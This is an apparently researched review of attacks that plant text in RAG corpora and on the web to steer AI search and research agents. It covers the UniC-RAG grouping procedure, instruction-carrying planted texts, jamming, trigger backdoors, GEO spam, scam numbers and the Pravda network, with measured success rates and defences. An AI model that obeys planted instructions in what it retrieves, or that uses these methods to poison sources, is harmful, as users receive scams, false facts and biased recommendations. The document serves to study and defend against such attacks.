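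These results cast doubt on an earlier claim for CorruptRAG. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added correct knowledge as a defence, both versions of CorruptRAG kept an answer rate of about 80% on Natural Questions, while PoisonedRAG fell to 14%. In the benchmark, the first version's rate collapsed, even though it apparently had more planted texts per question. A single planted text among five results can't score above 0.33 on this retrieval measure, so the benchmark team must have planted several.

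In the original Natural Questions collection, most of the tested questions had only one correct passage among the five results. A new product, a small company or an obscure person may well have just as little coverage or less. Coverage of a well-documented subject is more like that in the expanded collections, where a spammer would need many more documents or higher-ranked ones.

### UniC-RAG and 500 unrelated questions

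PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG need separate text for every question, so an attacker would have to plant many texts to reach a broad public. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to change the answers to 500 varied questions with only 100 planted texts. The attacker knows the questions and the retriever's parameters but can't read the corpus.

They first sort the questions into groups. The usual method, k-means, produced groups of very uneven size, two of which contained more than 25 questions each. The texts for those two groups reached the results for only 53.7% of their questions. Geng and colleagues replaced k-means with a method that keeps the groups even:

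1. Pick 100 of the questions at random, one to start each group.
2. Add to the first group the remaining question that is most similar, on average, to those already in it.
3. Repeat until the group has five questions, then fill the next group in the same way.
4. If any questions are left over at the end, put each in the group it most resembles.

Each group then gets one text. One part of the text is the same in all 100 and contains an instruction to the language model. The other part is 50 tokens, optimised with HotFlip to match the group's questions. The search for each new text starts from the previous finished text instead of from blank tokens. On Natural Questions, this starting point raised the answer rate with five retrieved passages from 60.4% to 70.2%, and the even groups raised it to 82.2%.

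In the main tests, the instruction was to include a link in the answer. The language model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta.

| Collection | Passages | Retrieval rate, k = 5 | Answer rate, k = 5 | Retrieval rate, k = 20 | Answer rate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.7 million | 94.2% | 82.2% | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| HotpotQA | 5.6 million | 99.6% | 90.8% | 99.6% | 92.2% |
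| MS MARCO | 10.0 million | 84.4% | 73.2% | 89.8% | 78.0% |
| Wikipedia | 47.8 million | 87.6% | 68.2% | 93.0% | 77.0% |

Across all the main tests, the retrieval rate averaged 93.2% and the answer rate 81.2%, so the model included the link in its answer in about 87% of the cases where it received a planted text. The paper's abstract gives an answer rate above 90%, but in these tests only HotpotQA exceeded that figure. The planted text needed both its optimised tokens and its instruction. Without the tokens, the instruction was never retrieved. Zhong and colleagues' passages, which have no instruction, were retrieved for 69.4% of the Natural Questions queries but never put the link in an answer.

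The word "universal" in the paper's subtitle needs qualification, because Geng and colleagues built the texts for the same 500 questions on which they reported these rates, and each text had to match only five of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif's 100 passages, tested on new general questions, did far worse on most retrievers. When Geng and colleagues tested rewordings of the 500 questions, the answer rate with five results fell from 82.2% to 76.4% on Natural Questions and from 73.2% to 53.4% on MS MARCO. The texts can therefore still work on reworded questions, but this test does not show that they would match questions about something new.

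The choice of retriever also helped the attack. The main tests used Contriever with the dot product, a combination that earlier work had found very easy to attack. Even when the Natural Questions queries were grouped at random, the planted texts were retrieved for 72.2% of them. On HotpotQA, the retrieval rate with five results fell from 99.6% on Contriever to 61.4% and 64.2% on two versions of DPR, but the model still adopted the link in nearly every case where a planted text was retrieved.

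An attacker who can plant 500 texts does not need UniC-RAG. In the same experiments, a simpler attack that put each question in front of an instruction had a higher answer rate on all four collections, reaching 97.2% on Natural Questions. However, UniC-RAG needs only a fifth as many texts.

Besides rewording the questions, Geng and colleagues tried two other defences. Retrieving 30 to 50 passages, which dilutes PoisonedRAG, made UniC-RAG more effective on most collections. All the planted texts carry the same message, so a text built for one group of questions can also affect a question from another. The second defence, InstructRAG, has the model explain how the retrieved passages support its answer, but planted texts that told the model to refuse still produced refusals for 70.4% of questions.

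### Kinds of effect

A false fact fits only one question or a few related ones. A spammer who wants to affect many answers needs content that can go into any of them, such as a link. Geng and colleagues tested four kinds of message containing a link on HotpotQA, including a fake software update and an invitation to invest. With five results, the link appeared in 81 to 98% of answers. They counted any answer that contained the address, so the rates don't measure how many people would trust or follow it.

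Product recommendations are harder to measure. Zou and colleagues mention making answers favour one brand as a possible aim, but their main tests used factual questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif's invented phone reached the search results, but they didn't measure whether a language model would recommend it. SafeRAG, a 2025 security data set, includes "soft ads", or advertising blended into ordinary text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that typical RAG components were vulnerable even to obvious attacks in SafeRAG's tests.

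A jamming attack makes the system refuse to answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov introduced it, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues included three versions in their benchmark. On the original Natural Questions collection, the three versions produced refusals for 59, 85 and 87% of questions. In the medium expansion, the rates fell to between 1 and 5%. Users may not suspect an attack, because the system seems to lack the relevant documents. Jamming could suit a competitor of the service, or someone who wants to keep a subject out of its answers.

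Some jamming attacks target every question that contains a certain word or phrase, called a trigger, and so resemble concept-specific documents. The benchmark included three such attacks. On Natural Questions, AgentPoison caused refusals for 99% of the questions containing its trigger, BadRAG for 35% and Phantom for 0%. BadRAG and Phantom did much worse than in their original papers, although the benchmark team tried to reproduce them faithfully. The team thinks AgentPoison did well because of its trigger design, which would be of little use if ordinary users never typed the trigger.

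An attacker can also bias an answer without writing anything false. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) describes an attack that plants true passages that all support the attacker's chosen side of a disputed question. Suppose a system retrieves six passages about a proposed bypass, three in favour and three against. If an attacker adds three accurate passages in favour that rank above the ones against, the model receives six passages in favour and none against. It may then summarise its sources faithfully and still give a one-sided answer. Checking each passage for errors won't reveal the problem, because the bias lies in the selection. The paper's proposed filter, BiasDef, therefore examines how the retrieved passages are distributed between positions.

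An embedded instruction can produce many of these effects, a practice known as indirect prompt injection. The document contains a command for the language model instead of a claim for the reader, and the model may obey it because instructions and source material arrive in the same input. This suits a universal document because one command can apply to any question, but commands are also easier to recognise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a language model as a detector, and it caught 95% of texts with an embedded instruction but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts, which phrase everything as a statement of fact. Models also follow some commands less readily than others. In tests by Geng and colleagues using five retrieved results, 46 to 57% of HotpotQA answers complied with planted instructions to output harmful computer commands, compared with at least 81% for instructions to output links. Part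 of the difference came from retrieval, which fell to about 88 to 90%.

### Rank, prior knowledge and the choice of model

These experiments varied the number of results the model received, not their order, so they can't show whether a planted text ranked first influences the answer more than one ranked fifth. Adding results had mixed effects. PoisonedRAG did worse once the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted for the question, while CorruptRAG did about as well with 30 results as with five. In the UniC-RAG tests on HotpotQA, going from five results to 20 cut the answer rate from 72.8% to 54.8% for Llama 2 13B and from 83.8% to 76.0% for GPT-4o, but raised it slightly for Llama 3 8B. The retrieval rate was 99.6% in all these cases, so the differences came from how the models handled the text.

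A model's training can also protect it from planted text. In one of PoisonedRAG's failures, the planted text called the CH₃COO⁻ ion "sulfate". GPT-3.5 still gave the correct name, acetate, although the attacker had planted every retrieved passage. The planted text also mentioned the usual name, which probably helped. Zou and colleagues attribute such failures to "parametric bias", the influence of what a model learned in training. This protection is limited because operators add retrieval so that the model can report things it didn't learn. A model that rejected every passage that contradicted its training would miss real changes, such as a new chief executive. Training also can't help a model contradict an advertisement for a brand that didn't exist when the model was trained.

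The benchmark gives little evidence that stronger models are harder to fool. The table shows answer rates for seven of the ten models that Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested on the original Natural Questions collection.

| Language model | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, first version | Instruction to give a false answer | Instruction to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 91% | 94% | 84% |
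| GPT-4o | 54% | 85% | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 76% | 90% | 94% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 85% | 65% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 89% | 94% | 78% |
| Llama 4 | 60% | 86% | 83% | 57% |

GPT-4.1 resisted PoisonedRAG no better than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did worse than either. Claude was clearly the most resistant when the planted text told it to give a false answer, but against plain false statements it did about as well as GPT-4o. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in retrieved text, but false statements are harder to deal with because the model can't tell them from true ones without other evidence.

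All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to systems in use in late 2026. Newer models may be better at noticing contradictions between sources. That would help on well-covered subjects, but not when every retrieved passage repeats the same unfamiliar claim.

The question sets are another reason for caution. PoisonedRAG's answer rate on Natural Questions was 97% in the original paper and 62% in the benchmark. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute the drop to the language model, which changed because Google has withdrawn PaLM 2, but Zou and colleagues had also reported 97% with GPT-4. The CorruptRAG team found 69% with only one planted text per question, more than the benchmark found with several. Both used GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of questions and the retrieval settings must matter a good deal. Each of these figures is based on 100 questions, so a rate of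 62% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way.

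## Tests of planted text in AI web search

On the open web, ordinary readable text can reach many people if it is on the right page, so a spammer often doesn't need optimised tokens or a copy of the user's question. An AI search tool may run several searches for one question, and the same few pages tend to appear in the results. On obscure subjects, there may be few other pages to find.

### Sub-queries and recurring pages

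AI search tools rewrite a user's question into a better search query, as Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. Deep-research agents, which write long reports with citations, send many related searches, or sub-queries. A question about the best dating app might lead to separate searches for reviews, prices, safety and complaints.

Suppose that each sub-query has a chance p of returning a planted page. If the m sub-queries are independent, all of them miss the page with a chance of (1 − p)^m, so

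chance of retrieving the page at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^m

| Chance per sub-query (p) | 1 sub-query | 5 sub-queries | 10 sub-queries | 20 sub-queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

Real sub-queries are not independent, because they all come from the same question. Ten sub-queries with nearly the same wording return nearly the same pages, so the last nine add little and the formula gives too high a figure. It can also give too low a figure. If an agent splits a question into five distinct aspects and the planted page matches exactly one of them, p averages 20% and the formula gives 67%, but the agent finds the page every time.

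A spammer can raise p by adding text to a page that search engines already return for many questions. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech measured how common such pages are. They used 176 queries on eleven subjects, including how to cancel Xfinity internet service, where to have brunch in Detroit and which dating apps suit divorced men over 50. Most of the queries were rewordings by a language model. The team ran the queries through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which searched Google.

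Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites with user-generated content, mainly Reddit. For at least ten of the eleven subjects, each agent retrieved at least one such page for two or more queries. A single page came up for as many as 48% of the queries on its subject. In STORM, 48 pages recurred across queries about cancelling Xfinity, but only one recurred across queries about weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health sites dominate those results.

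One edit could affect several agents at once, as the team argues, but the agents' recurring pages overlapped less than one might expect from systems using the same search engine. STORM and Co-STORM, which also share much of their code, had 37 of 181 recurring pages in common.

### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which a search engine has few pages to return. A planted page on that subject has few other pages to outrank, and few pages contradict it.

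Few people search for a subject that nobody has written about, so a spammer who publishes pages on one may reach hardly anyone. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) considers attackers who create the demand themselves by introducing people to an invented term, such as "Algorithmic Sanctuary Zones". When those people later type the term into an AI tool, it finds the attacker's pages. The researchers discarded terms that users would be unlikely to remember.

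Another version attaches an invented detail to a real event. In one example, people at the 2026 Singapore Airshow or on social media hear that small aircraft are always red, then ask an AI tool about it. News sites cover the airshow thoroughly, but only the attacker has written about the supposed colour rule, so a void can exist even within a well-covered subject.

### Thirteen words in a search result

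The Cornell Tech team tested an attack on recurring pages by simulating comments instead of posting them. Their software intercepted search results on the way to the agent and added a sentence whenever a chosen page appeared. The agent saw the sentence only if it found that page by itself.

Each planted sentence had about 13 words and recommended an invented product or service, such as a cryptocurrency, a dating app or a firm that cancels internet contracts. It followed the extract, typically about 25 words long, that a search engine shows under a link. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the planted sentences. The table gives results with one altered page per subject.

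| Agent | Runs that retrieved the page | Reports naming the product, when the agent retrieved the page | Reports naming the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's headline range of 38 to 51% covers only runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. The range across all runs was 22 to 37%, which better indicates how many users would see the product. Altering three pages per subject raised the all-runs range to 33 to 46%, mostly because the agents were more likely to find at least one of them.

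Some invented products were easier to promote than others. When STORM retrieved the altered page, its reports always mentioned the roadside-assistance firm but never the cryptocurrency. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov suggest that a model is more likely to mention an unfamiliar name if it fits naturally into the subject. Each agent was run only a handful of times per subject, so the exact rates are unreliable.

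One test varied the length of the planted text for a single subject, cancelling Xfinity. With about 8 words, the reports named the service from the planted text in only 15 to 43% of the runs that retrieved the page, although the agents usually cited the page. With about 20 words, Co-STORM and STORM were already close to their highest rates of naming the service.

A 13-word addition makes up a third of a short extract, which favours the attacker. The team therefore also gave the agents complete Reddit threads of about 1,000 words, with about 130 planted words at the end. They altered three pages per subject, and the planted text made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved. The agents named the product in 30 to 53% of the runs that retrieved an altered page, and in 18 to 31% of all runs. The team compares these results with those for one altered extract and finds a modest drop at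 most. But the rate after retrieval was 9 to 12 points lower for every agent than in the test that also altered three pages, so the surrounding text offered some protection.

The simulation leaves out obstacles a spammer could face, such as moderators deleting the comment or the search engine omitting it from the extract. But the team always put the text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to miss it, and a real spammer could try to get a comment near the top.

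Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from sites with user-generated content, and cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 queries. OpenAI Deep Research took 0.4% of its citations from such sites, or 3 of 748. The team didn't attack either commercial agent, because that would have meant planting false text on the live web. OpenAI's low figure suggests that its agent filters its sources, though it may read pages that it doesn't cite.

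### Defences for research agents

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that none of the three kinds of defence they studied stops the attack without making the reports worse. Their measurements support a weaker conclusion, because blocking whole sites barely changed the reports' measured quality. Filters on input or output text mostly failed to detect the attack.

To test blocking, the researchers made Co-STORM discard every result from eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This removes anything planted on those sites, but not text on a spammer's own website. The average number of pages per query fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the reports' average score from an automatic grader fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The team warns that the grader mainly measures how well the model writes up its material, so it could easily miss the loss of first-hand accounts of a restaurant or a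 product, which nobody has measured.

The team tried filtering incoming text by perplexity, a method that catches the gibberish in optimised passages. They compared 300 altered extracts with 300 genuine ones of similar length. The altered extracts had lower perplexity because a language model had written the added sentence, in smoother prose than most forum posts. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore have removed more genuine extracts than altered ones.

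A language model could check each result for signs of manipulation. The team rejected this as too expensive, although they estimated that checking only user-generated pages would add just 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, compared with 33 to 61% for checking every page. They did not report how many planted sentences such a check would catch.

They also looked for signs of the attack in finished reports by comparing the report from each successful attack with a clean report on the same query. The two had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent. Clean reports on different queries about the same subject averaged 0.72 to 0.80. One extra recommendation hardly changes a long report, so this comparison can't reveal the attack. An operator also would not normally have a clean report for comparison.

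### An invented concept on the live web

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University tested ten consumer search tools with real posts. Six were Chinese, and the other four were ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and a Google tool that they call only "Google AI". They ran the tests in March and April 2026, before Google clarified that its spam policies cover manipulation of AI answers.

To find out which sites the tools cite, the researchers first put 120 questions to each tool and collected 17,211 citations from 6,356 domains. The 20 most-cited domains accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of citations, depending on the tool. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites, and rated 15 of them as having low or medium barriers to posting.

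Next, they used ordinary accounts to publish articles on nine sites that the tools often cited and that accepted new members. One set of articles described the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a made-up concept. Another discussed whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years, and a third promoted an invented keyboard. Each article contained made-up names or numbers so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. Before posting, they checked that none of the tools already repeated these details. They then asked the tools five questions on each subject every day for a week.

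Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* reports that eight of ten AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week, including all four tools outside China.

| Tool | Answers linking to a planted article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 of 32 (94%) | 53% |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 (45%) | 6% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 (37%) | 0% |
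| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 (35%) | 10% |

Each count starts on the day the tool first cited an article, which raises the rates. ChatGPT's count covers 20 answers at five questions a day, so it probably first cited an article on the fourth day. Over the whole week, its rate would be about 20%.

A link is also weaker evidence than a repeated detail. In more than a third of its answers, Perplexity linked to the articles but repeated none of the planted details. Grok averaged 52 citations per question in the earlier survey, compared with about 10 to 13 for the other three, so a link from Grok may be one of dozens.

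The planted articles on the other two subjects mostly failed to get cited. On the question about programmers, Perplexity linked to a planted article in 11.4% of its answers, and the other three tools outside China never did. None of these four tools cited the keyboard articles within the week. Across all ten tools and three subjects, 176 of 1,004 answers linked to a planted article.

Competition probably explains the result on programmers, since people had already written a great deal about that question. It doesn't explain the result on the keyboard, which was as fictional as the protocol and had no real pages about it, so planted text can fail even in a data void. The tools may use different sources for product questions, but Liu and colleagues changed the subject, the competition and the type of question together, so they can't tell which mattered.

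The keyboard may also have been an unusual subject. In a follow-up, the researchers posted one article on each of three sites about ten more invented subjects. For nine of the subjects, at least one of the ten tools produced a citation or a planted detail. This standard is lenient, but the result shows that the protocol's success did not depend on a lucky choice of subject.

### The choice of site and the number of posts

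Liu and colleagues compared sites by writing matched articles about five little-known holiday destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first in every pair. The best result on the rarely or never cited sites took 20 posts, and 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site produced no citations within a week.

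They also posted between 1 and 20 articles on Sohu, a Chinese site, using a different invented subject for each quantity. Total citations across the ten tools rose from 24 with one article to 128 with 20. ChatGPT never cited any of the articles, and Google AI cited only those on the three subjects with the fewest articles. Differences between the subjects may also have contributed to the increase.

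The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic, and the vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes. Within an hour, the Chinese tool Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated a planted detail. The researchers treat this as a single confirmed case, not as a measure of how often GEO vendors succeed.

### Hot dogs and deodorant

The best-known demonstration is by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he describes getting both tools to tell people that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. He had published one article on his personal website, which ranked technology journalists by their performance in a supposed contest in South Dakota. He told Scientific American in an interview that the site gets little traffic (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*).

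The subject of this test was a nearly perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search interest in the subject was flat, which made it easy to dominate. The test shows that one page can change an answer when nobody else has written on the subject, but not that it could do so for a real contest with published results.

In a test closer to ordinary advertising, marketer Deana Burke invented a deodorant for sensitive skin. According to it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*, she bought a domain for $11.25 on 2 July 2026 and built a three-page website in about an hour. One page compared magnesium with baking soda for sensitive skin. She also published an article on the newsletter platform Substack. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that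 three weeks later, ChatGPT and other chatbots were recommending the deodorant, in some cases ahead of brands in clinical trials.

This result is more worrying than the hot dog result because deodorant is a crowded market. But even in a crowded market, few pages may answer a narrow question, such as one about a particular ingredient and skin problem. The result is therefore little evidence of how often the brand would appear when someone simply asks for a good deodorant.

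In a test that ConsumerAffairs reported, asking an AI tool the same question twice changed about half of the brands it suggested. A single favourable answer therefore doesn't show how often the tool would suggest a brand. A proper test of planted text would fix the questions in advance, ask each one many times before and after planting the text, and count the failures too.

Both demonstrations succeeded on websites that their authors controlled, while the Fudan team's 40 WordPress posts failed. Time may be part of the reason, since Burke waited three weeks and the Fudan team stopped counting after one week. Search engines may also have ranked Germain's personal site higher than they would a new one. People rarely publish failed demonstrations, so the successful ones are a poor guide to the usual outcome.

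Other tests have had similar results. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025), who works for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, describes inventing a maker of luxury paperweights and spreading three conflicting false accounts of it. Almost every AI tool he tried used some of the false information. He concluded that AI tools favor the most detailed story, but he tested only one fictional company, and Ahrefs has a commercial interest in persuading brands to publish more about themselves.

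Smithsonian Magazine reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an illness called bixonimania, supposedly linked to computer screens. Chatbots went on to offer it as an explanation for sore eyes and pink eyelids. A user could get the false answer by describing symptoms, without knowing the invented name.

### Whether the wording of a page matters

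Before these tests of where to publish, Aggarwal and colleagues had studied how to write a page to optimise its visibility in AI answers. Their paper, *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2023), introduced the term GEO and found that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears. These are ordinary features of readable text, and a writer can add them without knowing anything about the retriever.

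The experiments started from pages that the search had already found, so they measured the chance of adoption and not the chance of retrieval.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) casts doubt on how much the usual advice helps on the live web. The study compared cited and uncited pages within the same website, because a respected website may use more statistics and also receive more citations for other reasons. In this comparison, the recommended practices lost their apparent effect, but matching users' questions still predicted citations in all five of the study's checks. This suggests that relevance to the question matters more than a persuasive style, though it doesn't directly refute the original experiments, which concerned pages already in the results.

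In the same study, the models named some brands from memory when web search was switched off. A spammer's new web page can't change what a model has already learned, so established brands keep an advantage.

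## Recorded abuse and the rules against it

Marketers, scammers and propagandists already get their content into AI answers. In the recorded cases they used ordinary web pages and posts, and it is often unclear whether they were targeting AI tools or only search engines.

### The GEO trade

Much of what GEO agencies recommend is ordinary marketing. According to Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, brands have spent the last couple of years posting more on Reddit and YouTube, publishing more articles and press material, and redesigning their websites for AI crawlers. Agencies also advise them to publish detailed product specifications and user guides. Tools such as Profound and Peec track how AI answers describe a brand.

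The trade becomes spam when the content's only purpose is to influence the answer. *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole*, an article by the search-marketing agency SEO Sherpa, describes a very profitable business in biased "best of" lists and manufactured brand mentions. The vendor that the Fudan team hired for $14 sold this kind of service. Spam is hard to identify from the content alone, because a satisfied customer, a paid poster and a fake customer account may all post the same comment, though only the satisfied customer is honest.

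The same methods can damage a rival. Charlie Marchant, who runs the agency ExposureNinja, told Digiday that a company could pay for forum posts, reviews, comparison pages and sponsored articles that make a competitor look worse. Jordan Parkes of ZeroClick Labs said that rivals can't really push a brand down in ChatGPT but can "trash your reputation". Charlie Terry, head of the marketing company CEEK, thinks this is much harder than people assume, especially against established brands, because AI tools combine many sources.

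Terry's view is consistent with the benchmark results in which adding correct passages made most planted texts fail. Digiday reports no confirmed case of a company poisoning answers about a rival, and the people it quotes work in marketing. Such a case would be hard to confirm, because a bad review that a rival paid for can look just like an honest one. Some brands already respond by posting corrections in the same Reddit threads, which adds more text from companies with a stake in the answers to the pages that AI tools read.

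### Fake and abandoned shops

In September 2026, Podqi tested how often AI tools send shoppers to unsafe websites. Podqi sells protection against counterfeiters, so it has a commercial interest in the results. According to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands. Each tool gave 2,265 answers, three to each question about each brand. Podqi then checked the domain records, redirects, security certificates and prices of the 4,437 sites that appeared in the answers.

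A risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Podqi could not explain the difference. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% gave a warning. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers with a risky site, while Perplexity did so in only 2%.

These figures do not measure the chance of being sent to a scam, because "risky" covers both suspected fakes and dead sites. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that Podqi flagged 718 domains, 351 of them suspected fakes and 367 dead. A dead site can't take anyone's money, although a scammer may later buy the address and open a shop there. Podqi also chose the brands in advance and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. It classified the sites with a different AI model in each of the test's two rounds.

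Questions about regional websites led to risky answers most often, in 16% of cases. About forty of the affected brands had no local shop, so the tool had no genuine page to find. Over a third of the risky sites in these answers had a country ending or a region's name in their address, which made them look official. Plain questions about where to buy a brand led to risky sites less often, in 6% of answers, but only one of those 82 answers carried a warning.

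The problem was about half as large for big brands as for others. Landymore (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that scammers can manipulate ordinary search engines too. Podqi's test covered only chatbots, so it can't show whether shoppers would have been safer using a search engine.

The test also doesn't show that anyone built these shops to fool AI tools, because a fake shop that ranks well in a search engine will also reach a chatbot that uses the engine's results. The same doubt applies to an earlier case, in which the scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned shops in ChatGPT's recommendations. Some copied Russell & Bromley, a shoe brand that no longer existed as an independent retailer. Android Authority reports only that researchers suspect "AI poisoning". AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports a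 similar claim from a director at Norton, which sells security software. He believes that scammers have worked out how to design fake sites to appeal to AI tools.

### False customer-service numbers

Gizmodo notes that con artists have planted false support numbers in Google's results for years. Victims call a number that appears to belong to an airline or a bank and give their card details to a scammer. AI answers make this easier because they often present a single number as the official one, without showing the page it came from.

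Google's AI summaries repeatedly displayed scam phone numbers, and callers reported losing money, according to the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes another case, in which Perplexity gave researchers a scam call centre's number when they asked for the official Emirates reservations line.

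Researchers at Aurascape, an AI security company, found the Emirates number and believe it belongs to the first real campaign aimed at AI systems. The scammers had planted false airline numbers on YouTube, Yelp, WordPress blogs, and hacked government and university sites. Spreading a number this widely takes planning, and its appearance on several unrelated sites gives an AI system some grounds for treating it as correct. The pattern is the best evidence so far that scammers target AI answers deliberately. But someone who only wanted to rank in ordinary search results could spread the number in the same way, and Aurascape sells protection against the threat it describes.

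Nobody has a good estimate of how common scam phone numbers are. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI tools 178 questions about companies' phone numbers. A wrong number may be out of date, or the model may have made it up, so the 36% figure measures error rather than fraud.

### The Pravda network

The largest known case of political flooding is the Pravda network, a group of websites unconnected with the Russian newspaper. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. At the time, it had more than 190 sites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, later counted nearly 300 active sites. According to *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez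 and Blachez, 2026), the network published 6.3 million articles in 2025, compared with an earlier NewsGuard figure of 3.6 million for 2024.

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda. The propaganda articles could do this by entering models' training data or by turning up when a chatbot searches the web, though only the second route is corpus poisoning.

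NewsGuard was much more certain. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, said that NewsGuard had confirmed a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots rather than human readers. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The quotation shows that the idea was in circulation, but not what the people running the network intended.

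Researchers have since tested chatbots in quite different ways.

| Test | Questions | Chatbots | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the network, each put in three ways | 10 | 33.55% of 450 answers repeated the claim |
| Universities of Manchester and Bern, April 2025 | 13 prompts, each entered 32 times in all | 4 | 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site |
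| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 | 300 queries in five languages | 4 | 18% of answers cited sources linked to the Russian state |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese or Iranian false claims, each put in two ways | 6 | About three-quarters of answers debunked the claim |

In NewsGuard's first audit, a third of the prompts imitated someone trying to produce propaganda. The others asked either a neutral question or one that assumed the claim was true. According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots debunked the claim in 48.22% of answers and gave no proper response in another 18.22%. Only 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked to Pravda articles, according to UNITED24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots*. Most of the repeated falsehoods therefore came without a visible link to the network.

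Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised this audit for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters. They ran the Manchester and Bern test to see whether grooming or data voids better explained the results. They took five prompts from NewsGuard and wrote three about widely debunked claims and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They argued that if grooming had worked, references to Pravda would appear across all kinds of prompt. Instead, all 34 references came from prompts about very specific claims, 14 from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from their own. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

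These results are good evidence that the network has not changed what chatbots say about the war in general, but much weaker evidence about intent. A propagandist who deliberately filled data voids would produce the same pattern, with citations on obscure subjects and none on well-covered ones. This argument appears in Lawfare, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a data void on purpose. The "data void" and "grooming" accounts can both be true, because the first explains why the pages get retrieved and the second concerns why somebody wrote them.

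The studies' methods may also explain some of the difference between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, used more hostile prompts and counted answers differently. The 416 answers in the other study came from only 13 prompts, so changing a few prompts could have changed its result considerably.

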